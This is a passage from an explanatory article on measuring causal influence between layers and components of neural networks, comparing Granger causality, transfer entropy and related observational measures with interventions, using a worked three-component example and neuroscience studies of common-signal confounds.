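# Measuring causal influence between the layers and components of a neural network

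## What does it mean for one part of a network to influence another?

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, using constants set during training (its weights). These steps are grouped into layers, and each layer works on what earlier layers produced. One run from input to output is a forward pass, and the numbers computed along the way are the network's activations.

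Research on causal influence in neural networks tries to establish which parts of a network act on which others. Engineers want to know this so that they can remove parts that do nothing useful. Interpretability researchers want to know it because explaining how a trained network arrives at its answers largely means describing which parts passed what to which. Researchers use observational measures and interventions. Observational measures are statistics computed from recorded activations without altering the network, such as correlations, similarity scores, and Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past improves the prediction of another. In an intervention, the researcher sets an activation to a value other than the one the network computed and observes the effect.

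Users of both families describe their results as "influence" or "information flow", which causes much confusion. *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (2019), a theoretical paper that covers both brains and artificial networks, begins with the question of how to define that colloquial phrase mathematically. There are at least three reasonable definitions, and they can give different answers for the same pair of components.

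### Inside a transformer layer

Most of the relevant experiments use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. Each layer changes these vectors in two steps. First, several attention heads run in parallel, each taking a weighted average of information from the current and earlier positions and passing the result to the current one. Then an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", a small neural network) processes each position separately. A component is any part whose output a researcher can record and change separately, such as a head, an MLP block or a whole layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) analyzes several models, including Gemma 2 2B, which has 234 heads and MLP blocks, and Qwen3 4B, which has 1,188.

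Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the layer for the common design that normalizes each step's input. In slightly altered notation, with $h_l$ for the vectors that enter layer $l$:

$$u^{\mathrm{att}}_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

$$h'_l = h_l + u^{\mathrm{att}}_l$$

$$u^{\mathrm{mlp}}_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h'_l))$$

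$$h_{l+1} = h'_l + u^{\mathrm{mlp}}_l$$

Norm rescales each position's vector to a standard size. The two additions are residual connections: each adds a step's input, unchanged, to its output. Nothing ever replaces $h$, so after $L$ layers it is a running sum,

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \left(u^{\mathrm{att}}_l + u^{\mathrm{mlp}}_l\right),$$

where $h_0$ holds the vectors that the model looked up for the input tokens. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this sum the residual stream. They also showed that the attention term splits further. Programmers usually stack the heads' results and multiply the stack by one large matrix, but giving each head its own block of that matrix and adding up the products yields exactly the same numbers. So every head, like every MLP block, puts its own separate term into the sum.

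That term is the component's update, and for a whole layer the update is $h_{l+1} - h_l$. The distinction between the update and the stream is easy to miss, but it matters when comparing layers. The stream after layer 40 is the stream before it plus the layer's update, so recordings from the two places will usually look alike if the update is small. The updates of two layers have no such built-in overlap. The claim that "layer 40 resembles layer 41" is therefore unclear unless we know whether the researchers recorded the stream or the updates.

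The residual stream computes nothing. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and a component can read its input from some directions in that space and write its output to others. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head typically works with a subspace of only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily share the stream without interacting. A component's output stays in the stream for every later layer unless a later component cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few heads and neurons do this.

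These equations cover the standard design. *Residual Stream Duality in Modern Transformer Architectures* (2026) discusses newer designs in which a layer uses attention to select among the outputs of earlier layers. The plain sum no longer holds for those designs.

### Three claims that share a phrase

"Information flows from A to B" can mean any of the following.

1. **A and B are statistically dependent.** Knowing A's output narrows down what B's output might be. Correlation and mutual information measure this. Mutual information is symmetric, so it gives no direction, and a common input (a third signal that drives both) is enough to produce it.
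2. **A helps to predict B.** A's past improves the prediction of B's next value beyond what B's own past already allows. This has a direction, but it is still a fact about recordings.
3. **Changing A changes B.** If someone sets A's output to a different value, B's output comes out different.

*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026), a paper about living systems, draws the same distinctions. The classic treatment of the gap between prediction and change is *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008), which computes both quantities on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update at once by a fixed rule based on their own state and their two neighbours' states. Its main example, rule 54, produces a repeating background with patterns, called gliders, that move across it.

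In the background, each cell runs through a short cycle. Its own past predicts its next state almost perfectly, so a neighbour's state adds almost nothing and the predictive measure is close to zero. But the cycle exists only because the neighbours keep driving it. Flipping a neighbour would change the cell, so the interventional measure is about as high in the background as in the gliders. Averaged over the whole run, for influence one cell to the right, the predictive measure was 0.080 bits (0.193 when it also took the other neighbour into account) and the interventional measure was 0.523 bits. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) contains a more extreme case, in which the predictive measure is 0 bits but causal strength should be 1 bit under the paper's postulates.

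Causal influence does not imply even statistical dependence. A component that outputs the same vector on every input is statistically independent of everything else in the network, because it never varies, yet deleting it could severely disrupt every later layer.

Lizier and Prokopenko think prediction fits the everyday idea of information transfer better than causation does, because it picks out the gliders. They recommend using interventions first to find the real sources, then using the predictive measure to study what those sources contribute. That seems right. But the question of which components act on which others concerns the third claim, and the first two provide only evidence about it.

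### Why the wiring diagram does not settle it

Neuroscientists have to discover which regions of a brain are physically connected, but a neural network's source code specifies all of its connections. One might therefore hope to determine from the code how the parts influence one another, without measuring anything.

The problem is that the residual stream connects nearly every component to nearly every other. Each update stays in the stream's running sum, so every later component receives an input that includes it. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin et al., 2026) gives the exact rule for GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads that is the field's standard test model. A head receives connections from every component in the preceding layers. An MLP block also receives connections from the heads in its own layer, and the output receives connections from every component.

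*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) counts 32,491 connections in total. Of these, 28,512 run from one head to another, three for each pair, because a head uses its input in three separate ways (two to decide which positions to draw on, one to decide what to take from them). Another 3,744 link a head with an MLP block or with the initial token vectors, 78 run among the MLP blocks and token vectors, and 157 go to the output. The number becomes much larger if token positions are also treated separately. On short prompts from a single task, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) counts about 590,000 connections for GPT-2 small and more than 25 million for Llama-3-8B.

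So the diagram can rule out influence from later layers on earlier ones at the same position, between heads in the same layer, and from later tokens on earlier ones. It cannot confirm that the influences it permits have any meaningful effect. The weights provide more information. Elhage and colleagues multiply one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights to see how strongly the later layer can read what the earlier one added. Whether the network uses that capacity on a given input depends on the activations.

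Experiments suggest that most of the permitted connections matter little on any one task. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that works backwards from the output, overwrites one connection at a time with its value from a different prompt, and discards the connection if the model's predictions barely change. When tested on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should continue with a number above 17, the algorithm kept 68 of roughly 32,000 connections. The important connections also often skip layers. In the subgraphs that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports for the Pythia models, 62.2% of the connections in Pythia-70m and 88.7% in Pythia-410m bypass at least one layer.

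It would be convenient if such a subgraph were the true wiring diagram, the one in actual use. Chen and colleagues give a reason for doubt. They searched GPT-2 small for sets of connections that could complete sentences with the right person's name while every other connection carried zeros, and they penalized the second search for reusing what the first had found. Both searches succeeded with perfect accuracy, one with 1,158 connections and the other with 1,289. The two sets had 96 in common. (A network with some 96% of its connections at zero is not in its normal state, so this is a result about which connections suffice for the task. It leaves open how much the intact model relies on each.)

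### Where the variation comes from, and what counts as time

Dependence and prediction are statistical notions, so they apply only to things that vary. A network with fixed weights always produces the same activations for the same input, so all the variation in its activations comes from the inputs. Language models ordinarily pick their next token at random, but that happens after the forward pass.

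In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) show that, for common smooth activation functions such as tanh, the mutual information between a network's input and one of its layers is infinite when the inputs are continuous. When the inputs are discrete, it equals their entropy for practically any setting of the weights. Earlier studies had plotted this quantity rising and falling during training. According to Goldfeld and colleagues, those curves came from rounding the activations into bins and tracked how tightly the activations clustered. Bian and Bollt (2025), in *The problem of infinite information flow*, prove something similar for transfer entropy, the information-theoretic relative of Granger causality. In a deterministic system with continuous values, transfer entropy is, under mild conditions, either zero or infinite. The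 finite values reported in practice depend on the resolution of the estimate and the amount of data.

An observational result is therefore about both the network and the dataset, and sometimes mostly about the dataset. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) note in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that a layer may contain information only because the input already did. Their safeguard is to check whether an equally simple function could read the same information directly from the input.

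Prediction also needs a past and a future, and a network offers three candidates.

The equation $h_{l+1} = h_l + u_l$ looks like a step in time, with depth as the time axis. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, reads it that way and treats tokens as particles that push on each other from layer to layer. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) also treats the stream as a process indexed by layer. But the series is short, between 6 and about 100 steps by Farid's count, and the rule changes at every step because each layer has its own weights. A single component, such as a head in layer 7, also has no past along this axis because it runs only in its own layer, whereas the stream has a value at every depth.

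If token position is treated as time, each attention head produces a time series as long as the text, because it runs at every position with the same weights. The difficulty is that a component acts on later layers at its own position within the same time step, so its most direct influence has no delay. Its effects on later positions travel through attention or, when the model is generating text, through the chosen token, which becomes part of the next input.

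**Recurrent step.** A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step and feeds its state at each step into the next. Li and colleagues discuss a long short-term memory (LSTM) network that read Amazon reviews one character at a time and had a single neuron that tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The past activity of such a neuron does affect its later activity. Of the three cases, this is the closest to the brain recordings on which neuroscientists use predictive measures.

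A result along one axis does not carry over to another. For example, a signal could help predict the next layer but not the next token position. Farid counts training as a further kind of time, but training changes the weights, and the measures discussed here hold them fixed.

### The three-component example

A very small network makes it possible to work out each measure by hand. It has one token position, no Norm, and a residual stream with four slots. The input is a signal $s$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It sits in slot 1, and the other slots start at 0. Three components run in order, and each copies one slot into another:

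| Component | Reads | Writes | Stream afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (input) | | | $(s, 0, 0, 0)$ |
| A | slot 1 | output $a$ to slot 2 | $(s, a, 0, 0)$ |
| B | slot 1 | output $b$ to slot 3 | $(s, a, b, 0)$ |
| C | slot 2 | output $c$ to slot 4 | $(s, a, b, c)$ |

A's update is $(0, a, 0, 0)$, and likewise for the others. Since every component makes a perfect copy, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are equal on every input. A's update is already in the stream when B and C run, so the wiring would allow A to feed both. But A feeds only C, because B reads nothing from slot 2.

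## What do Granger causality and transfer entropy measure between components?

Granger causality and transfer entropy measure how much one signal helps predict another. Researchers developed them for systems they could record but not easily alter, such as economies and brains. A neural network is easy to alter, so the main attraction of these measures here is that one set of recordings can serve for every pair of components.

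### Comparing two predictions

Ding, Chen and Bressler, in *Granger Causality*, trace the idea to Norbert Wiener, who proposed that one signal influences another if knowing the first improves the prediction of the second. Clive Granger turned this into a procedure based on linear regression. Call the source signal $x$ and the target signal $y$. The researcher fits two models that predict the next value of $y$. The reduced model uses only $y$'s own past, and the full model uses the past of both signals. Each model makes errors, and the variance of those errors shows how poorly it predicts. Granger causality is the log ratio of the two variances:

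$$GC_{x \to y} = \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2 \frac{V_{\text{reduced}}}{V_{\text{full}}}$$

The measure is 0 when $x$ does not improve the prediction and 1 bit when $x$ cuts the error variance to a quarter. Ding and colleagues use the natural logarithm and omit the factor of one half, so values from different papers may need rescaling before comparison.

Transfer entropy makes the same comparison with entropy in place of error variance. The conditional entropy $H(y_t \mid y_{\text{past}})$ is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about $y$'s next value once its past is known. Transfer entropy is the amount by which $x$'s past reduces that uncertainty:

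$$T_{x \to y} = H(y_t \mid y_{\text{past}}) - H(y_t \mid y_{\text{past}}, x_{\text{past}}) = I(y_t ; x_{\text{past}} \mid y_{\text{past}})$$

The expression on the right is a conditional mutual information: what $y_t$ and $x$'s past share beyond what $y$'s past already contains.

For Gaussian signals, the two measures are equal. A Gaussian variable with variance $V$ has entropy $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e V)$, so subtracting one entropy from the other cancels the constants and leaves half the log ratio of the variances. *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (Shao, Logothetis and Besserve, 2022) credits this result to a 2009 paper by Barnett and colleagues. *Relating Granger causality to directed information theory for networks of stochastic processes* (Amblard and Michel, 2009) extended it to more than two signals. For other distributions, the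 two measures can differ. For example, if $y$ depends on the square of $x$ and $x$ is symmetric around zero, a linear regression finds no relationship, but transfer entropy is positive.

Both measures have a conditional form that accounts for a third signal $z$ by including its past in both models. Ding and colleagues give two reasons to use it. If $x$ acts on $y$ only through $z$, a pairwise test can't distinguish this from a direct connection. And if $z$ drives both but reaches $x$ sooner, a pairwise test shows an influence of $x$ on $y$ that does not exist.

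A method that Ding and colleagues attribute to John Geweke can also split Granger causality by frequency. At each frequency, the total dependence between two signals is $-\ln(1 - C)$, where $C$ is their squared coherence. Coherence is symmetric, so it gives no direction, but the method separates the two directions. This is less useful along the depth of a network, because a series of 12 layers can resolve only about six frequencies.

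### From activations to a test

To apply either measure to a network, the researcher first has to choose a time axis. If token position is time, the standard formulas miss a component's influence on other components at the same position, because they use only the source's earlier values. Amblard and Michel describe directed information, which includes this influence by adding a term for dependence within the same time step to transfer entropy. That term is symmetric, so it does not show which signal is the source. In a transformer, the architecture determines the direction, because influence within a position can only run from an earlier component to a later one. But as Ding and colleagues note, dependence within a time step can also come from a common input, which the architecture does not rule out.

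The standard regressions assume that one rule holds at every time step. If depth is treated as time, this assumption fails because the weights change from layer to layer. Shao and colleagues had a similar problem with brief bursts of brain activity, so they let the regression coefficients change at every time step and estimated them across many repetitions of the burst. The equivalent for a transformer would be a separate regression for each pair of layers, with different prompts as the repetitions.

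The researcher then reduces each component to a signal. A head's output in GPT-2 small is a vector of 768 numbers. Both measures can handle whole vectors, but a linear model that predicts one head's vector from another's has 768 × 768 coefficients, or about 590,000. Recording a single number per component, such as the vector's length or its projection onto some direction, takes much less computation. Which number the researcher records can determine the result. In the three-component example, every output is +1 or −1, so its length is always 1. A constant signal cannot predict anything, so a researcher who recorded lengths would find no influence anywhere in that network.

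The conditioning set is the set of signals that both models can use. It normally includes the target's own past and may include other components. Amblard and Michel stress that any influence found this way is relative to the set of signals observed, and that adding or removing a signal can change the result completely. If the conditioning set is too small, the effects of common inputs remain. The three-component example shows a different problem that arises when the set is too large.

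A full least-squares model never fits its own data worse than the reduced model, because adding a predictor can't worsen the fit. An F-test checks whether the improvement is larger than an irrelevant predictor would produce by chance. For transfer entropy, a common alternative is to shuffle the source signal many times and count how often the shuffled version gives a transfer entropy at least as high as the original.

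Testing every pair of components also produces false positives. GPT-2 small has 11,298 pairs of heads and MLP blocks in which one can feed into the other, so a 5% significance threshold would flag about 565 pairs even if no component influenced any other. Researchers can run as much text through the network as they like, and with enough text even tiny improvements in prediction become significant. The size of the improvement is therefore more informative than whether it is significant, provided that the size reflects influence.

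### The three-component example

In this network, A copies the input $s$ into $a$, B copies $s$ into $b$, and C copies $a$ into $c$. C runs only once, so its output has no past to condition on, and without other conditioning variables transfer entropy reduces to mutual information. The input is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so $H(c) = 1$ bit. Since $a$ determines $c$, their mutual information is also 1 bit. The same calculation gives 1 bit for $a$ and $b$, although B never reads $a$.

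Conditioning on the common input $s$ does not solve this problem, because $s$ determines everything in the network. $H(c \mid s) = 0$, so there is no uncertainty about $c$ left for $a$ to reduce.

| | $a$ and $b$ | $a$ and $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shared information, no conditioning | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Shared information, conditioned on $s$ | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| What happens to the other signal if $a$ flips | nothing | it flips |

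Conditioning removes both the false link and the true one. With regression, the result is undefined rather than zero, because both models predict perfectly and the ratio of their error variances is 0/0.

This is because leaving $a$ out of the reduced model does not stop A from driving C, and the model can predict $c$ just as well from $s$. Shao and colleagues make the same point about these measures in general: the reduced model leaves out the source without removing its influence, so it does not describe what would happen if someone cut the connection.

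### What changes when the signals are noisy

The measures do better when $a$ varies in ways that $s$ does not determine. Suppose that $a$ equals $s$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, that $b$ equals $s$ plus noise of its own, and that $c$ equals $a$ plus noise with standard deviation $\tau$. All the noises are independent. If we know only $s$, the variance of $c$ is $\sigma^2 + \tau^2$. If we also know $a$, it falls to $\tau^2$. The information that $a$ gives about $c$ beyond $s$ is therefore

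$$I(a ; c \mid s) = \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2 \left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\right).$$

The corresponding value for $a$ and $b$ is 0 whatever the noise levels, so conditioning on $s$ now removes the false link and keeps the true one. But the size of the result has little to do with how strongly A acts on C:

| $\sigma$ relative to $\tau$ | Information from $a$ about $c$, given $s$ | Change in $c$ when $a$ rises by 1 |
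|---|---|---|
| ten times | 3.33 bits | 1 |
| equal | 0.5 bit | 1 |
| one tenth | 0.007 bit | 1 |
| zero | 0 bits | 1 |

The low values also make the link harder to detect. An F-test at the 5% level has about a 50% chance of detecting it with fewer than ten samples when $\sigma$ equals $\tau$, but requires nearly 400 samples for the same chance when $\sigma$ is a tenth of $\tau$.

The formula gives 0 when $\sigma = 0$, and infinity when $\tau = 0$ and $\sigma > 0$. These are the only two values that Bian and Bollt's theorem allows for a continuous-valued deterministic system.

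A trained network normally adds no noise during a forward pass. Instead, any variation in $a$ that the conditioning set leaves undetermined takes the place of $\sigma$. This could be information that A collected from other token positions, for example. The result therefore depends heavily on what the researcher left out of the conditioning set. If the set contains everything that A read, for instance because it includes the whole residual stream, then $\sigma$ and the measure are both zero.

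The forum post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* describes the same difficulty in terms of causal graphs. Many methods for inferring such graphs assume that the graph is faithful, which means that its structure accounts for every case where two variables are independent given some others. The post argues that no faithful graph exists over a network's activations, because every neuron is a deterministic function of the layer below. In the three-component example, $a$ and $c$ are independent given $s$, even though A feeds C directly.

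### Deterministic influences that transfer entropy misses

Shao and colleagues analyze two failures of this kind in brain recordings. One occurs when two regions are so closely synchronized that one signal is a constant multiple of the other. The target's past then contains everything in the source's past, so transfer entropy is zero however strongly the source drives the target. They say it is unclear how often real recordings come close to this level of synchrony, though their analysis suggests that strongly correlated signals are at risk of the same failure.

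The other failure is that transfer entropy does not reflect the effect of an input that is identical on every trial. In their example, the source receives a pulse of size $\alpha$ at a fixed moment, and the target moves by $b\alpha$ one step later, where $b$ is the strength of the connection. Doubling the pulse doubles the response but leaves transfer entropy unchanged, because adding the same amount on every trial shifts the average of each signal without altering how the signals vary around it. Similarly, transfer entropy from a transformer component whose output never varies is zero, even if later layers depend on that component.

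Shao and colleagues consider a remedy that builds on work by Ay and Polani and on *Quantifying causal influences*. In a model of the system, they cut the connection and feed the target an independent copy of the source, a signal with the same statistics but no relation to the source's current activity. They then measure how much the target's distribution changes. This solves the synchrony problem in the three-component example, correctly giving 1 bit from A to C and 0 from A to B. It still misses the pulse because the copy also contains it, so they propose drawing the copy from a quiet period before the event.

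Both versions are interventions simulated with a fitted model. Neuroscientists have to simulate them because they can rarely swap one region's signal for another, but a researcher who has a network's weights can make the swap directly.

### Influence and what it is about

Granger causality and transfer entropy also do not identify what a signal conveys. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover raise this objection in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*. They argue that neuroscientists who speak of information flow may mean either that one area drives another, whatever passes between them, or that information about a particular variable, which the paper calls the message, travels from one area to the other. Granger causality measures driving and does not account for the message.

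Earlier work by members of the same group showed that in certain communication networks with feedback, the greater Granger influence runs opposite to the direction of the message. This happened under ideal measurement conditions, so better data would not fix it. It could arise if, for example, a receiver keeps reporting its current guess and the sender transmits only corrections. The sender's signals then depend heavily on what the receiver last reported, even though the message travels only from sender to receiver.

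Within one forward pass, a later layer cannot send information back to an earlier one, so this reversal requires a loop, such as a recurrent network or a model that reads its own output. Even without a loop, it can be unclear what the influence is about. One head might help to predict another because both respond to sentence length, when the researcher wanted to know which of them passes on a person's name.

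Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover propose a definition of information flow that includes the message. They describe the system as a graph with a separate copy of every node for each time step. Each node receives transmissions, computes something from them and sends out the results. Anything a node keeps in memory counts as a transmission to itself. The researcher chooses a message $M$, such as which of two pictures an animal saw, and asks whether information about $M$ flows along each connection at each time step.

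The paper requires that information about the message never disappears from the whole system and then reappears later. Simple definitions fail this requirement. For example, a node that holds a message bit $M$ might send a random bit $R$ along one connection and a bit that records whether $M$ and $R$ differ along another. Neither bit alone gives any information about $M$, so a definition that examines connections one at a time would find that the message had vanished and then reappeared in any node that combined the two bits. Conditioning solves this, because once $R$ is known the other bit reveals $M$ exactly. The paper's definition therefore uses conditional mutual information, and it guarantees an unbroken path from where the message enters to suitably defined outputs.

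This definition is better for following a particular piece of information through a network, but it is observational by design, so it does not show whether a component uses the information it receives. In the three-component example with $s$ as the message, the residual stream makes $a$ available to B, so the connection from A to B carries a full bit about $s$. But B does not use $a$, so changing $a$ does not affect $b$.

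### A proposal for transformers

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for evaluating claims about parts of neural networks, proposes a way to use these measures between transformer layers. Its home page names no authors, and one of its pages gives 16 May 2026 as its last update. The material is documentation, with formulas, commands for running a script and tables for interpreting scores, and it reports no experiment that tests the proposal.

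The main account, Mechanistic Validity's *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy*, uses layer order as time. For an earlier component $X$ and a later component $Y$, it defines transfer entropy as

$$T_{X \to Y} = I(Y ; X \mid \mathrm{Pa}(Y) \setminus X),$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}(Y)$ is the set of all components that could influence $Y$, and the backslash removes $X$ from that set. The procedure estimates this value for every pair on many random resamples of the data, and keeps a connection only if it appears in more than a set fraction of them. The documentation of a separate software package, in CausationEntropy's *Statistical Foundations*, gives 0.6 to 0.8 as typical thresholds for this kind of selection. The result is a graph of candidate connections, which the researcher can compare with one found by intervening.

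The advantage of the observational method is that it needs only one set of recordings, whereas testing each pair of components by intervention takes a number of experiments that grows with the square of the number of components. Mechanistic Validity presents the method as a way to generate candidates before checking the most promising ones with activation patching.

According to Mechanistic Validity, the method cannot distinguish causation from the effect of an unobserved common input, so its results need confirmation by intervention. *C03 — Transfer Entropy* adds that a high score may reflect noise passing from one component to another, unrelated to the task. *C08 — Observational Causal Sensitivity Estimation* says that a related score cannot separate direct effects from indirect ones.

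These limits mostly concern false positives, which a screening method can tolerate because later interventions will expose them. Missed connections are more serious, since nobody will test a pair that the screen has discarded. In the three-component example, the signals that could influence C are $s$, $a$ and $b$. Any one of them determines the other two, so each adds 0 bits once the others are known, and the method would return a graph in which nothing feeds C. Resampling does not help, because it removes chance connections and the exact copies are present in every sample.

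The pages on the individual measures use a much smaller conditioning set, the target's own state one layer earlier. Mechanistic Validity's *C07 — Granger Causality* writes this state as the activation of head $j$ in the previous layer. But that is a different head with the same number, so its activation is not the target's past.

With so little in the conditioning set, common inputs can again be mistaken for influence. In the three-component example, C has no earlier state, so the formula gives 1 bit from A to C and also 1 bit from B to C, although B does not influence C. The project's pages disagree about this. The transfer entropy page claims that the measure can tell genuine transmission from two heads reading the same part of the residual stream, while the Granger causality page warns that common inputs from the residual stream can confound that measure. Both pages note that the two measures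 are equivalent for Gaussian variables, so the pages cannot both be right in general, and the example supports the warning.

It is also unclear what the accompanying script, `07_ocse.py`, computes. The main account describes conditional mutual information with resampling. The page on sensitivity estimation says the script either multiplies the squared gradient of the target with respect to the source by the source's variance, or fits a regression and reports the share of variance explained. The gradient and regression scores can give opposite answers. In the three-component example, the gradient score is correctly 1 from A to C and 0 from B to C, but the regression score is 1 for both. The gradient does better because it comes from the network's equations and describes the effect of a small change to the source, so it is closer to an intervention than to a statistic on recordings.

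The abbreviation has a third meaning in CausationEntropy's *Standard Causal Entropy*, where oCSE stands for optimal causal entropy. This procedure adds predictors one at a time by conditional mutual information, then removes any that are unnecessary. Applied to C, it would have three equally good first choices, $s$, $a$ and $b$, and any of them would leave nothing to explain. Which one it kept would depend on how it broke the tie.

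The sample may also be too small. The documentation's example command uses 40 prompts. If each prompt supplies one observation, a linear regression on 40 or more other components will generally fit the data perfectly, regardless of how the network works.

No published study appears to have computed Granger causality between the layers of a transformer and then checked the results against interventions. Much of the literature that combines Granger causality with neural networks studies influence between outside time series rather than between a network's own components. Sultan and Ombao (2025), in *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*, and Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, train networks to forecast series such as brain recordings or simulated data, then use the trained networks to infer which series influence which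 others.

The closest test between layers is *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026), which covers four sizes of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-0.5B. For a given neuron in an MLP block, it ranks the earlier neurons and attention outputs by a relevance score. It then keeps the top-ranked inputs at their actual values, replaces the rest with their averages, and checks whether the neuron's input stays close to its original value. This compares a ranking with an intervention, but the ranking is not Granger causality. The intervention also changes only what reaches the neuron directly, so the check does not cover influence that travels through other components.

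## How do shared and copied signals make unconnected components look coupled?

In the three-component example, the outputs of A and B share a full bit of information because both copy the input $s$, although neither acts on the other. Neuroscientists have studied such false links in detail because an electrode usually picks up much more than the activity next to it. Their simulations and recordings show when these links appear and which corrections remove them, and some of the corrections also work for the layers of a neural network.

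Many of these studies use coherence, the strength of the linear relation between two signals at a given frequency. Bastos and Schoffelen (2016), in *A Tutorial Review of Functional Connectivity Analysis Methods and Their Interpretational Pitfalls*, explain the calculation geometrically. The researcher cuts both recordings into segments and finds each signal's amplitude and phase at the chosen frequency. Each segment then gives an arrow whose length is the product of the two amplitudes and whose angle is the difference in phase. If the phase difference is similar in every segment, the arrows add up. If it varies at random, they cancel. Squared coherence divides the squared length of the average arrow, $|S_{12}|^2$, by the power of the two signals:

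$$C = \frac{|S_{12}|^2}{S_{11} S_{22}}$$

It runs from 0 to 1. Some papers report the square root instead, but all the values below are squared.

Two signals can be coherent without interacting. A common input may drive both, as $s$ drives A and B. Each recording may mix several sources, with the same source appearing in both. Or a signal from elsewhere may appear in one recording later than in the other. All three can occur in a transformer. Two heads may respond to the same word, a recording of the residual stream is a sum of many components' updates, and a signal may reach one component several layers or tokens after it reaches another.

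### A common signal, worked by hand

Suppose that two channels record the same white signal $u$, meaning one whose past says nothing about its next value. Each channel also has white noise of its own, and all these signals have variance 1:

$$x_1 = u + n_1, \qquad x_2 = u + n_2$$

Each channel has variance 2 and their covariance is 1, so the correlation is 0.5 and the squared coherence is 0.25 at every frequency, although nothing passes between the channels.

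An obvious correction is to subtract a third channel, $x_3 = u + n_3$, from both. This removes $u$ completely, but $n_3$ is now in both signals and takes its place. With a fourth channel, the researcher can subtract within separate pairs instead, and the correlation disappears:

| Signals compared | What they contain | Correlation | Squared coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | $u + n_1$ and $u + n_2$ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
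| $x_1 - x_3$ and $x_2 - x_3$ | $n_1 - n_3$ and $n_2 - n_3$ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_3 - x_4$ | $n_1 - n_2$ and $n_3 - n_4$ | 0 | 0 |

Both effects appear in real recordings. Cohen and Tsuchiya (2018), in *The Effect of Common Signals on Power, Coherence and Granger Causality*, analyzed recordings from the brains of 13 fruit flies, made with a row of electrodes 25 micrometres apart. Every electrode measured voltage relative to the same reference wire in the fly's thorax, so any activity at that wire entered every channel. Coherence between neighbouring electrodes was close to 1 at low frequencies and levelled off at about 0.8 at high ones. Between electrodes 175 to 325 micrometres apart, it was still about 0.5 at high frequencies, where the researchers expected no real coupling between brain regions. If a common signal accounts for all of the 0.5, it was more than twice as strong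 as the local activity.

Cohen and Tsuchiya then subtracted neighbouring channels from each other. For pairs of differences that shared no electrode, coherence fell to between 0.025 and 0.15 at low frequencies and to nearly zero at high ones. For pairs that shared an electrode, it rose with frequency towards 0.25, the value in the second row of the table.

Granger causality between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is zero in both directions, because past values of a white signal predict nothing. The dependence exists only within the same time step (zero lag). In a simulation by Cohen and Tsuchiya, adding a white common signal to two unconnected channels raised their coherence from 0 to about 0.3 but left Granger causality close to zero.

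Common signals can still distort Granger causality. When the same researchers added the signal to a pair in which one channel did drive the other, coherence rose but Granger causality fell, because the extra variation made the true influence harder to detect. The fly data showed something similar. Before subtraction, Granger causality below 50 Hz was weaker between adjacent electrodes than between more distant ones, which is physiologically implausible. After subtraction, it was stronger between closer pairs.

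### When the common signal arrives at different times

Now let $u$ reach the second channel one step late, so that $x_1$ at time $t$ contains $u_t$ and $x_2$ contains $u_{t-1}$. The past of $x_1$ then includes the value of $u$ that will appear next in $x_2$. Using that past to predict $x_2$ reduces the error variance from 2 to 1.5. The common input therefore looks like a one-way influence, with a Granger causality of 0.21 bits from the first channel to the second and 0 in the other direction.

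When a hidden source affects two series at different times, collecting more data makes a false causal link between them more likely to be reported. Arai (2019), in *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence*, ran 10,000 simulations per condition in which a hidden source sent random shocks to two series. When the shocks arrived simultaneously, the standard test gave no more false positives than expected. When they arrived at different times, the test often reported a false link with only 75 time points, and almost always did with 1,000. The shared shocks make the two series statistically dependent even though neither influences the other, and a larger sample makes that dependence easier to detect.

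Bastos and Schoffelen simulated two signals that did not influence each other but received input from a third source, one after one time step and the other after two. When they analyzed only the two signals, Granger causality analysis showed a strong influence from the one reached first to the one reached second. This false link disappeared when they included the third source in the analysis.

A signal that reaches many places can produce far more false links than true ones. In *Functional Brain Networks*, Blinowska and Kaminski (2013) copied one channel of human brain activity, recorded from the scalp, several times and gave each copy its own delay and noise. If a source reaches $N$ channels, pairwise measures can find $N$ true links and $N(N-1)/2$ false ones among the copies. For 20 channels, that is 20 true links and 190 false ones. A model fitted to all the channels at once recovered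 the true pattern, but those channels included the source.

### When a cleaner copy appears to drive a noisier one

A common signal can also create a false direction of influence when it reaches both channels with the same delay, if it is autocorrelated, meaning that its past helps predict its next value. Suppose $u$ still has variance 1, but each value is nine-tenths of the previous one plus a random change. The first channel records $u$ exactly, and the second records $u$ plus white noise of variance 1.

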